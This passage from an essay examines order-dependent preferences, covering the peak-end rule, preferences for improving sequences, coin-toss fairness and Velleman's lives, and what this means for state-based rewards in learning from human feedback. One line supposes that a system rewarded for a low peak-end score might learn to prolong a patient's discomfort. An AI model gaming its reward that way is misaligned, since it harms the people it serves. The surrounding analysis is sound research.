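where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. The integral is a sum over very short moments. The function v is there because the scale of instant utility might only rank moments, without showing how much better one is than another. If the scale does measure those differences, a further axiom lets us drop v and add up the instant utilities directly.

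The proof shows why order doesn't matter under these axioms. If an episode is divided into equal parts, the first and third axioms together allow us to score each part separately and add the scores, but an early part could still be scored differently from a late one. The first axiom rules this out. It implies that a pleasant minute followed by nine neutral ones is worth exactly as much as the pleasant minute alone, and so are nine neutral minutes followed by the same pleasant one. The pleasant minute must therefore get the same score whether it comes first or last.

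The peak-end rule breaks the first axiom, because adding a neutral moment to the end of 2-5-8 lowers the judged pain from 8 to 4. It also breaks the third. Under the rule, 8-2 scores 5 and 6-6 scores 6, so 8-2 is judged milder. But adding a moment of pain at level 1 to the end of each episode changes the scores to 4.5 and 3.5, which reverses the ranking.

In the Bradley-Terry rule, a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, which has the same form as total utility. A designer who thinks this sum is the right way to value a trajectory is therefore committed to something like these axioms.

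Kahneman and colleagues add up feelings, and they accept that adding up events would be unreasonable, because how much someone enjoys a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They include this effect of order in the feelings themselves. The walk has a lower instant utility after tennis, and once the record includes that, the moments can be added.

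Suppose someone has lunch with a friend and a dental appointment on the same day. If the dentist comes first, she rates the appointment at −5 and the lunch at +6, for a total of +1. If the lunch comes first, she dreads the appointment while she eats and rates the lunch at only +3, for a total of −2. The sum of her feelings correctly favours going to the dentist first. Fixed rewards for "lunch" and "dentist" could not do this, because they would add up to the same total in either order.

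Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with the theory, both in treating the parts of an episode as separable and in giving every moment the same weight regardless of when it comes. A later reply, *Back to Kahneman*, argues that real episodes that meet the theory's conditions may be hard to find. The 1997 paper itself restricts the axioms to cases where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are what matter about an outcome. That decision is reasonable for a colonoscopy, but less obviously so for a household robot or a conversation with a chatbot.

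### The preference for things that get better

People can care about the direction of a sequence even when they are planning ahead and have nothing to remember. Economists usually assume that people want good things sooner and that a sequence is worth the sum of its parts. *Preferences for sequences of outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) reports experiments in which both assumptions failed. People may discount a single delayed reward in the usual way, but when they think of several outcomes as a sequence, they tend to want it to improve.

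Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) found that 83% of respondents preferred a five-year salary that rose gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. A dominance argument applies here too, because someone with the falling salary could save the extra money from the early years, spend as much each year as the rising salary would have allowed, and keep the interest.

This preference is harder to call a mistake. A worker may know that she wouldn't save the extra money, and she may expect yearly pay cuts to feel like a series of demotions. The dominance argument assumes that only the money matters, but a salary is also a sign of how an employer regards someone.

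Loewenstein and Prelec propose a model in which people prefer improvement and want to spread good things evenly over time. A discounted sum leaves out both motives. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* describes the model as adding a term for each motive to the summed utility of the outcomes. The improvement term can give the clip in which the robot breaks the plate at the start a higher score than the clip in which it breaks the plate at the end, although the sums are equal.

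The preference for improvement also depends on how the outcomes are spaced. The thesis *Contrast effects on sequence assessments* notes that Loewenstein and his colleagues found a weaker preference when there were long gaps between the outcomes. This may be because people stop thinking of widely spaced outcomes as a sequence.

### Memory, feelings and shape

These studies leave open at least three explanations for a rating that depends on the order of events. The person may have remembered or summarized the episode inaccurately, the order may have changed how the moments felt, or the person may care about the shape of the sequence itself.

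The case for a faulty summary is strongest in the cold-water experiment, but forgetting explains only part of the result. Most of the students could say which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that information, so Kahneman and colleagues describe duration neglect as a matter of attention. The 1997 paper mentions unpublished experiments in which people who chose between two hypothetical records of pain, one short and one long, almost always picked the one with less pain. When they judged such records one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. If people drop a preference as soon as they can see what it involves, that is good evidence that it was a mistake.

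Changes in feeling explain other cases. Fredrickson and Kahneman found that the small effects of a film's length on its rating came entirely from changes in how people felt while watching. Viewers who grew tired of a puppy film and rated it lower were reporting their experience accurately. Savouring and dread can also produce a preference for improvement, because people can look forward to a good ending and don't have to dread the worst part for long if it comes first. Contrast can add to this because a mild pain may be a relief after a severe one. In all these cases the sum of the feelings already includes the effect of order, so people's judgments don't need to be corrected for it.

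A person has a preference about shape if two sequences contain exactly the same feelings, she remembers both perfectly, and she still prefers the one that improves. Some philosophers defend such a preference about whole lives. The axioms of the 1997 theory exclude it by assumption, since they imply that only the amount of time spent at each level of feeling matters. They therefore aren't evidence that people lack the preference or would be wrong to have it.

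An earlier experiment by Fredrickson shows how hard the explanations are to tell apart. Pairs of strangers talked for several hours, some believing they would not continue after that day and others expecting to talk again on another day. Among people who thought it was over, feelings during the last conversation closely matched judgments of the whole relationship, while those who expected to continue showed no match. Recency can't explain this difference, because the last conversation was equally recent for both groups. People seem to give weight to an ending because they see it as an ending. They might do so because endings really matter to them, or because an ending makes a convenient snapshot to judge by.

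### From pain to feedback on AI systems

Most of this research is about how people judge their own pain and pleasure, while a rater judges the behaviour of something else. The closest parallels are the physicians who judged their patients' pain and the people who read Varey and Kahneman's records of a stranger's discomfort. Both groups followed the peak-end rule, so the rule doesn't require the judge to have felt the pain. But both were still judging suffering, and it's less clear that someone asked whether a robot did a good job would judge the same way.

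Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tests a related idea on 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The study used a model to learn how people valued the robot's behaviour from what happened before they stepped in. One version of the model was built on the assumption that this value fell steadily until the correction, and the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, on the assumption that it rose to a peak and then dropped.

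The steady decline fitted better. With the training setting that worked best, it predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.11 seconds for the peak-and-drop version. It was also better at inferring what the person wanted the robot to do. This isn't strong evidence against the peak-end rule, because the rule is about judgements people make after an experience, whereas these people stepped in during it. The two also define the peak differently. In Wang's model it is the best moment, while in the rule it is the most intense one, good or bad. The peak-and-drop version also had a harder task, since it had to estimate when each peak occurred.

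Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, treat the peak-end rule as a threat to their method, which fits summed rewards to people's choices between video clips. They point out that viewers may give too much weight to the later or more intense parts of a clip. They therefore showed the two clips side by side on an endless loop with no time limit, so that people could review every part. They hoped this would "partially mitigate" the effect but didn't measure whether it did.

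There is some reason to expect that letting people compare looping clips directly would help. People mostly avoided the option with extra discomfort when they could compare two records of pain directly, but mostly chose it when they had to rely on their memories of two cold-water trials. A looping clip also has no obvious last moment. But the extra discomfort is easy to see in a record such as 2-5-8-4, and the difference between two videos of a robot may be much harder to see.

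Bewley and Lecue raise the further problem that people may judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, or by what nearly happened. That would be a good reason to give the ending extra weight. Suppose a walking robot moves smoothly for two seconds and is tipping forward when the clip stops. A rater may mark it down because she can see that the robot is about to fall over, even if she remembers the whole clip accurately and has no general preference for clips that end well.

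## Values that depend on what happened earlier

Many everyday moral judgements depend on the past, even when everyone remembers it and nobody's pain or pleasure is at issue. Suppose Tom spends Saturday morning resting on his sofa. He is letting a friend down if he told her on Tuesday that he would help her move house that morning, but not if he never said so.

Part of the difference comes from the present situation, because the friend may be standing on the pavement with her boxes. But even if she has found other help and forgotten Tom's offer, most people would probably still think he owes her a phone call, and that he would owe her nothing if he had never promised.

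Whether turn-taking is fair depends on order. If Ana and Ben share a swing for four turns, each gets two whether the order is Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben or Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben. Most parents would call the first order fairer. One reason is that if it rained after the second turn, the second order would leave Ben with no turn. But even in good weather, whether it is fair for Ana to go next depends on who had the previous turn, and you can't tell that by looking at the swing.

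An apology has to come after the wrong. A flatmate who reads your diary and then says sorry has begun to make amends, but one who says sorry first has only warned you. If a reward model gave fixed scores to the reading and the apology, both sequences would get the same total because they contain the same two acts.

Anyone who keeps promises or takes turns has to look at the past, even if we only care about these customs because they have good effects. Tom has to know what he said on Tuesday to work out what he ought to do on Saturday. The good effects may well explain why the customs exist, since people can make plans when they trust each other's word, and children fight less when they take turns.

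### The mother who won't toss again

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives a well-known example of a preference that depends on the past. A mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. She tosses, and her daughter wins. Her son then argues that she should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving his sister the treat. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

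The son could repeat his argument after every toss he lost, and his sister could do the same, so a mother who accepted it would never hand over the treat.

Her preference is a problem for expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the treat is worth 10 whichever child gets it, then

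value of the toss = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so no choice of numbers makes the toss better than both of its outcomes.

Critics argue that such preferences make people abandon their own plans. The mother planned to give the treat to whoever won, but the critics say she should want another toss once her daughter has won. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina replied that these critics make a hidden assumption that a person ignores everything that led up to the present choice. Economists call this assumption consequentialism, though it differs from the moral theory of the same name. The assumption does not fit the mother, who values her daughter's win partly because her son could have won instead. That remains true after the coin has landed, so she can carry out her plan without changing her mind.

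Suppose the mother slightly prefers to give her son the treat but thinks a coin toss is fairer. If she ignored the toss once it was over, she would give him the treat even when he lost, and her daughter would never have had a chance. The toss is fair only if its result still determines what the mother does afterward.

Another objection is that people with preferences like hers can end up worse off by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that this doesn't show someone's choices are irrational if she values a prospect for its own sake, and not only for its possible outcomes.

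Real people don't all side with the mother. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) describes a pattern that we can illustrate with a lottery. Household A already has ten tickets, and you have ten blue ones to divide between households A and B. Most people give all ten to B, so that the chances are equal. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally, which is in effect a second toss.

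This switch was the most common pattern in the laboratory experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, and it didn't fade with experience. People who regard the switch as a lapse should want to commit in advance to the first allocation, or at least plan to keep it. The researchers tested for both, and the results strongly supported the view that people consistently care about more than the final result. The participants disagreed with the mother about what is fair after a draw, but their preferences, like hers, seem to have been stable and deliberate. A designer who wants to respect such preferences can't assume that everyone has the same ones.

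In *Buy-in Before Randomization* (jefftk, 2022), a parent describes tossing a coin to decide which child has their hair washed second. The child who loses then gives reasons why the toss was unfair, such as "I had to go first last time!" This complaint appeals to whose turn it is, which might have been a good reason not to toss the coin in the first place. The parent now won't toss until the children have agreed to accept the result, so they settle in advance that the toss will decide the order regardless of who went first last time.

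### Describing outcomes so that they include their history

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. He distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is the final result alone, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process that led to it. For example, a guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she wouldn't rush to grab it herself. Both ways of getting the chair have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

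The mother's preference fits expected utility theory if we use comprehensive outcomes, which include how a child got the treat. Suppose the treat is worth 12 when a child wins it in a fair toss, 10 when the mother gives it without a toss, and 6 when the son gets it from a second toss after his sister won the first. The first toss is worth 12, so the mother prefers it to giving the treat without a toss. After the daughter has won, giving her the treat is worth 12 and a second toss is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, so the mother refuses to toss again.

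This suggests an objection to the idea that order-sensitive values are special. Perhaps the mother only cares about outcomes, like everyone else, and we described those outcomes too crudely. Designers of reward models can likewise make their descriptions more detailed by adding a record of the past to the state, which is called state augmentation.

However, we can make any preference look consistent in this way. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Sen's example of a polite guest. A friend offers her two pieces of fruit and will eat the one she leaves. She chooses a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But she chooses the small apple over the big one, to avoid taking the best piece. Her choices violate transitivity, the rule that if you prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third,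 you should prefer the first to the third. The violation disappears once we count "taking the big apple and leaving my friend the small one" as a separate outcome.

Most people would accept that redescription. They may be less sure about Maurice, an example that Mamou takes from John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. If we treat "staying at home when I could have gone to Rome" and "staying at home when I could have gone mountaineering" as different outcomes, his ranking from best to worst is:

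1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

This list has no circle either. But we could break any other circle by splitting one of its options in two, so transitivity would never rule anything out. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

This applies to feedback on AI systems. Suppose a rater always picks the answer on the left, so she chooses A over B when A is on the left and B over A when B is on the left. If we describe the outcomes as "A chosen from the left", "A chosen from the right" and so on, her choices are consistent and her position bias counts as a preference. A designer who allows the mother's redescription therefore needs a reason to reject this one.

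Broome offers two rules. The first lets us treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us list as many outcomes as we like, but requires a person to be indifferent between two of them unless the difference justifies a preference. Both rules would let the mother distinguish between a treat won in a fair toss and one handed over as a favour, provided that fairness is a good reason to prefer the first, but neither would let the rater distinguish between left and right.

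Both rules require a judgement about which reasons are good. Broome (1993) therefore argues, in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, that people can't adopt either rule if they think, as many do, that rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. According to Broome, these people must accept that rationality doesn't limit practical preferences at all.

The philosopher James Dreier thinks Broome's rules are too strict, as Mamou explains. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that the alternative to staying at home was mountaineering. Maurice's preferences are rational if he does, but not if he hadn't noticed that they were circular or doesn't care what the alternative was. To check, Dreier would ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and "staying at home when I could have gone to Rome", a choice he could never face in practice.

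Mamou objects that this check tests for one particular reason. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice because she loves both skiing and Rome, but gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She might fail Dreier's check even though her choices make sense. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description includes everything relevant to the person choosing, so we would need a separate theory to judge whether the description is legitimate.

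Dreier's question still separates the most important cases here. The mother would readily say that the toss matters to her and explain why. Most raters who lean towards the left-hand answer would presumably say that the side of the screen doesn't matter, and like the people who chose between identical stockings, they may not know that it affected them. The redescription objection therefore shows that we can't use consistency to decide which differences in the past should count, but it doesn't show that values can't depend on the past.

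### Two lives with the same moments

Promises and coin tosses are about what people owe each other. The philosopher David Velleman makes a related claim about what is good for one person. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves until it ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into misery in old age. His argument goes roughly as follows:

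1. How well a person is doing at a moment depends only on that moment.
2. The two lives could therefore contain exactly the same amounts of momentary well-being, in opposite orders.
3. It is reasonable to think that the improving life is better for the person who lives it.
4. If the value of a life were the sum of its moments, this couldn't be reasonable, because the sums are equal.
5. So the value of a life isn't, in general, the sum of its moments.

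Velleman thinks most people would prefer the improving life, but the third premise requires only that the question be open, so his argument works even if that preference is mistaken. He adds that if a life's value were the sum of the value of its moments, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank. A biographer could announce after a few chapters that her subject was already fifteen years ahead, whatever happened next. We don't think about lives this way, even though we can say how well someone's first fifteen years went.

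Velleman disagrees with the philosopher Michael Slote's suggestion that good things simply count for more when they come late in life. Suppose a politician who knows nothing else about his life can choose to have ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that he wouldn't mind which. He would mind if we told him that the later success would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come before a sudden fall. He cares about what comes before and after the success, rather than how old he is when it happens.

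The value of a life may depend on more than how well off the person is at each moment. Suppose one politician struggles for years and then wins an election, while another struggles for just as long, then wins the lottery and retires. They could be equally well off at every moment, but only the first one's struggles led to the later success. If Velleman is right that this matters, no formula that uses only well-being scores can measure the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account. The peak-end rule and a bonus for improvement would both fail, because they would give these two lives the same score. A reward model would need information about what happened and how the events were connected.

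### Could the extra value lie in particular moments?

People who think a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments can reply that the two lives don't have equally good moments. Winning an election after decades of trying is an achievement, which is good for a person at the time she achieves it. Getting something she hoped for is also better than getting the same thing without having hoped for it. If we count these goods, the improving life has better moments and therefore a higher sum.

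Velleman tests the point about hopes by comparing two marriages. In one life, a woman has ten difficult years with her husband, and then the marriage becomes happy. In the other, she has the same ten years, divorces, and is just as happy with someone else. Velleman thinks the first life may be better because her efforts weren't wasted. To rule out fulfilled hopes as the reason, he supposes that during the ten years in both lives she also had an equally strong wish to start again with someone new, but didn't act on it. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which her efforts succeed.

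He also asks when the divorced woman is supposed to be worse off. It can't be during her second marriage, which is as happy from day to day as the first would have been. It could be during the first marriage only if later events can change how well she was doing at the time. But nobody says that a miserable childhood was less bad because the child grew up to be a success.

This answers the point about hopes better than the point about achievements. Someone who adds up moments can still say that a happy marriage is a greater achievement if it took ten years of work, so those later days are better for the woman even though they feel the same. They can still add up the values, but they have to give up Velleman's first premise, because the value of each moment then depends on what came before it.

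Velleman uses egg rolls to show how little this kind of addition may achieve. A second egg roll is worth less to a diner than the first. We can still add up what each one contributes, but only because we define its contribution as the amount by which it raises the total. Similarly, if we already know the value of a life, we can always divide it among the life's moments, but then adding up the moments doesn't help us find that value.

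A stricter version of the additive view avoids this problem. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues that we should judge a life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that its story matters only when it affects our experience. On this view, the two marriages are equally good if they feel the same. The view is consistent, but it implies that someone who learns from a personal tragedy is no better off than someone who suffers the same tragedy and learns just as much from an encyclopedia, unless the two experiences feel different. Many people think it matters that some good came out of the tragedy itself.

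The dispute about addition matters less for a reward model than it seems to. If earlier events can make a present moment more valuable, the designer can still add up the scores for each moment, but each score has to take the past into account. She could ignore the past only if the stricter view were right and she could measure feelings directly instead of scoring events.

### Does memory explain these judgements?

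People's preference for the improving life may also have a debunking explanation. Perhaps they imagine looking back on each life and judge it as they would any remembered experience, giving extra weight to the end. The peak-end rule would then favour the improving life, even though the moments in the two lives are equal. The preference would come from the same habit that led students to choose extra time in cold water.

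Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* gives a more sympathetic account of the same connection, in which people see their lives as stories because they are reflective and have long memories. This needn't discredit their judgements. Keeping a promise also requires memory, and we don't conclude that promises are an illusion. Anyone who wants to debunk these judgements has to show that memory distorts them, not just that it plays a part.

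There was good evidence that the cold-water choices were distorted, because people mostly avoided extra pain once they could compare written records of it. Velleman's readers can already compare both lives, and they know that the moments add up to the same total. If they still prefer the improving life, they aren't overlooking any extra suffering. They could be applying a habit where it doesn't belong, but comparing the totals wouldn't reveal that mistake.

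The debunking explanation is weaker when the ups and downs are identical. The peak-end rule gives the same score to the politician who wins the election and the one who wins the lottery, and to both marriages. If people see a difference between them, they must be responding to something other than the peak, the end or the trend. But Velleman relies on his own intuitions about these cases and on what he expects other people to think. A sceptic could also say that people like stories in which effort pays off, and mistake a good story for a good life. Velleman insists that he means a better life, not a better story, but his examples alone can't prove that his readers make the same distinction.

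None of this weakens the examples of the mother and Tom. The mother correctly remembers one fact, that her daughter won the toss, rather than summarising an experience. Promises, turns, apologies and fair draws are therefore the strongest examples of values that depend on what happened earlier. Velleman's marriages and elections are reasonable but less secure examples. A general preference for improvement is the weakest, because the peak-end rule predicts it and Velleman himself doubts that timing matters on its own.

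Even if a preference about the shape of a life is legitimate, it may not apply to everything a rater sees. Velleman concedes that a life with almost no story, such as that of someone kept semi-conscious from birth to death, would be worth only the sum of its moments. A two-second clip of an Atari game has hardly any story either, so his argument gives little support to a rater who marks it down for ending badly. A rater has a much better case for marking down a chatbot that writes a full page after the user asked it, ten messages earlier, to keep its answers short.

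## What a reward computed from the current state can represent

If someone asks for short answers and gets a page-long reply, a reward model can mark the reply down for ignoring the request only if the request is part of its input. A reward computed from the current state can therefore depend on the past only through what the designer includes in that state. This is easiest to see in a problem small enough to check every possible reward.

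### The key and the treasure

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated task in which an agent has to collect a key from one zone before going to another for treasure. Treasure without the key is worth nothing. The state contains only the agent's position, so it doesn't show whether the agent has the key.

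In a smaller version, a robot starts in a hallway with a cupboard at one end and a chest at the other. The key is in the cupboard. The robot makes two trips, each time going to one end and coming back. A visit to the chest is worth 1 if the robot has already been to the cupboard, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible routes:

| Route | First trip | Second trip | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
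| A | cupboard | chest | 1 |
| B | chest | cupboard | 0 |
| C | cupboard | cupboard | 0 |
| D | chest | chest | 0 |

If the state is only the robot's position, a trip to the chest involves the same positions and moves whether or not the robot has been to the cupboard. Every cupboard trip therefore earns the same total reward, k, and every chest trip earns the same total reward, t. Routes A and B both earn k + t, so no choice of k and t can rank A above B.

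Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the second trip counts for only a fraction d of what it would have counted for as the first. Then

A = k + d × t

B = t + d × k

C = k + d × k

A beats B only if k is larger than t, and A beats C only if t is larger than k, so no reward based on position can make A beat both, whatever the discount.

We can add one bit to the state. The bit starts at 0 and switches to 1 when the robot reaches the cupboard. The reward is 1 for reaching the chest while the bit is 1, and 0 for everything else. Route A earns 1 and the other three earn 0, which is the right ranking. The new reward is still state-based, because it depends only on the current position and bit.

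### Storing the part of the past that matters

The same trick, state augmentation, works for any reward that depends on history. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied it in 1996. In the version that Early and colleagues use, the return of a trajectory is

G = the sum of R(s, a, h) over all steps

where s is the state, a is the action and h is a memory. A fixed rule updates the memory after each step, using the old memory, the state and the action. The memory could hold the whole trajectory, but it often needs very little:

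| What the value depends on | What the memory has to store |
|---|---|
| Whether the robot has the key | One bit |
| Whether 50 steps have passed | The number of steps so far |
| How long the robot spent charging | The time spent in the charging zone |
| Whose turn it is on the swing | Who went last |
| Whether Tom promised to help | The promise, until he keeps it or his friend releases him |
| The worst moment so far | The highest pain so far |

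The last row is enough for the peak-end rule, since the current state already shows how bad the latest moment is. If a reward can use the state before and after each step, it can track the change in the peak-end score. For the pain record 2-5-8-4, with equal weights on the peak and the end, the calculation is:

| Pain now | Highest pain so far | Peak-end score so far | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
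| 2 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | +3 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | +3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The changes add up to 6, the peak-end score of the whole record. In the last row, five more minutes of discomfort at level 4 lower the score by 2, so a system rewarded for keeping the score low might learn to prolong the patient's discomfort.

A reward can need memory even when order doesn't matter. The average pain is the same in any order, but fixed rewards for separate moments can't reproduce it when some records are longer than others. Reproducing it requires remembering the number of moments so far and their total pain.

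### Tasks that no state-based reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the general problem. A designer, Alice, wants an agent, Bob, to carry out a task and can communicate it only through a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. The paper proves that, for each kind of task, there are environments and tasks for which no state-based reward works.

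The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The reward is a fixed number that may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Alice considers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. A reward expresses her task if the expected discounted returns from the starting state satisfy that task, however long Bob takes to learn. The environment sets the discount factor, but the researchers also show that some tasks still cannot be expressed when Alice chooses it.

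One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. In a household version, a robot passes a plant every morning and every evening, and should water it exactly once a day. The state records only the time of day. Let w₁ and s₁ be the rewards for watering and skipping in the morning, and w₂ and s₂ the rewards in the evening. The two good days earn

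w₁ + s₂ and s₁ + w₂

and the two bad days earn

w₁ + w₂ and s₁ + s₂

The rewards for the two good days and for the two bad days add up to the same total, w₁ + s₁ + w₂ + s₂, so the good days can't both have higher rewards than the bad days. Discounting the evening doesn't change this, because it only rescales w₂ and s₂. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has already watered the plant today solves the problem.

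Another example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never turns. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why a reward based only on the robot's current square can't express this rule. Under such a reward, the best actions in a square are the same however the robot got there. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal from every starting square, then north and east are both best actions in every square, so a robot that zigzags between them is also optimal, even though it turns.

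A state-based reward also can't make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever that policy is optimal, always choosing rock is too. The mother who would rather toss a coin than hand over the treat has this kind of preference. A designer could still reward the toss by making it an action and recording the result in the state.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of the unknown state rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state. The task is then to solve a list of inequalities, such as k > t and t > k in the treasure example. A standard method either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

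When the researchers applied this algorithm to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. Most of these environments had only four states and three actions. The result suggests that such failures aren't confined to contrived examples, but we can learn little from random tasks about how often people's actual values would cause one.

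In some finite environments, a state-based reward can express every task. With one state and two actions, for example, it can express any choice of acceptable policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem informally, as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task, but the original theorem is weaker.

### The exact conditions for a state-based reward

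In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when a state-based reward exists. They start from a person's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries, which produce histories with known probabilities. They count one policy as better than another if, from some point on, the person always prefers the first policy's lottery over histories to the second's.

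Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of choice by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. She never finds them impossible to compare.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
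4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

The mother with the coin breaks independence if the histories record only who got the treat and leave out the toss.

These four conditions hold if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function gives a number to each whole history, so it can respond to the order of events in any way at all. It also provides a reward for every step:

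reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, just as the changes in the peak-end table add up to 6. So under the four conditions, a reward that can depend on the whole past can express any ranking of trajectories. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

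A state-based reward requires a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories, A and B, and put the same step x in front of both. The condition is that

u(x, then A) − u(x, then B) = γ(x) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step x. The first step may make the difference between A and B matter less, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. The researchers state the condition without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. If γ(x) is 1, for instance, and a fair coin decides whether the person gets A or B, she doesn't mind which of the two has x in front of it.

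The five conditions together hold if and only if there are a reward r and a factor γ for which

u(x, then h) = r(x) + γ(x) × u(h)

for every step x and every history h, with u equal to 0 for an empty history. This covers ordinary discounting, where γ is the same for every step, and the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry rule, where γ is always 1.

The treasure example breaks the fifth condition. If each trip counts as one step, a trip to the chest or the cupboard is worth 0 on its own. After a trip to the cupboard, a trip to the chest is worth 1 and another trip to the cupboard is still worth 0. The condition would require 1 = γ × 0, which no γ satisfies. Once the state includes the bit, "reach the chest with the key" and "reach the chest without it" are different steps with different rewards, so the example no longer breaks the condition.

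Some preferences about order need no extra memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, analyse preferences that are memoryless, meaning that a shared first step never changes which of two continuations is better. They show that such preferences lead to a reward for each step and a multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues show that the multiplier can be above 1 in this case. If it is 1.1 at every step, the clip in which the robot breaks the plate first scores

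−4 + 1.1 × 1 + 1.21 × 2 = −0.48

and the clip in which it breaks the plate last scores

2 + 1.1 × 1 − 1.21 × 4 = −1.74

The early breakage now ranks higher, so a reward without memory can represent a steady extra weight on later events if the designer allows multipliers above 1. Such multipliers can't represent the effect of the key, because a trip to the cupboard changes the value of the chest but not the value of a second trip to the cupboard.

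Some preferences can't be represented by expected total reward, even if the reward depends on the whole history. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) considers someone who treats an event as an unacceptable risk. She ranks any plan with some chance of the event, however small, below every plan with none. This ranking violates the continuity condition that such a representation requires, and the violation has nothing to do with the order of events. But the paper shows that there can still be a best policy by her standards.

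### Combining people with different patience

A state-based reward can also fail for a group even when one would work for each person separately. Suppose a robot serves two flatmates, and each evening it can do a job worth 3 to Priya or a job worth 2 to Leo. Priya halves the value of a job for each day she has to wait, while Leo reduces it by only a tenth per day. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their discounted values.

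Priya's job is better tonight, by 3 to 2. For tomorrow, Leo's job is better, because its discounted value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and Priya's is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the state looks the same on both evenings, a state-based reward with one discount factor must rank the same job higher both times. The robot can keep to the plan if it stores the number of days that have passed.

Pitis (2023) states the general result in the title *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Designers of reward models routinely pool labels from many raters. If those raters differ in patience, a reward that represents their pooled preferences may have to depend on earlier states, even if the current state is enough to represent each rater's preferences separately and no rater has made a mistake.

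### The smallest memory that is enough

A designer could avoid missing anything by storing the whole past, but there would be too many histories to learn from. If each of ten messages could be any of ten things, there would already be ten billion. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the smallest sufficient memory from the person's preferences themselves. The method merges two histories when they meet three conditions:

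1. They end in the same physical state.
2. The person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.
3. They still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

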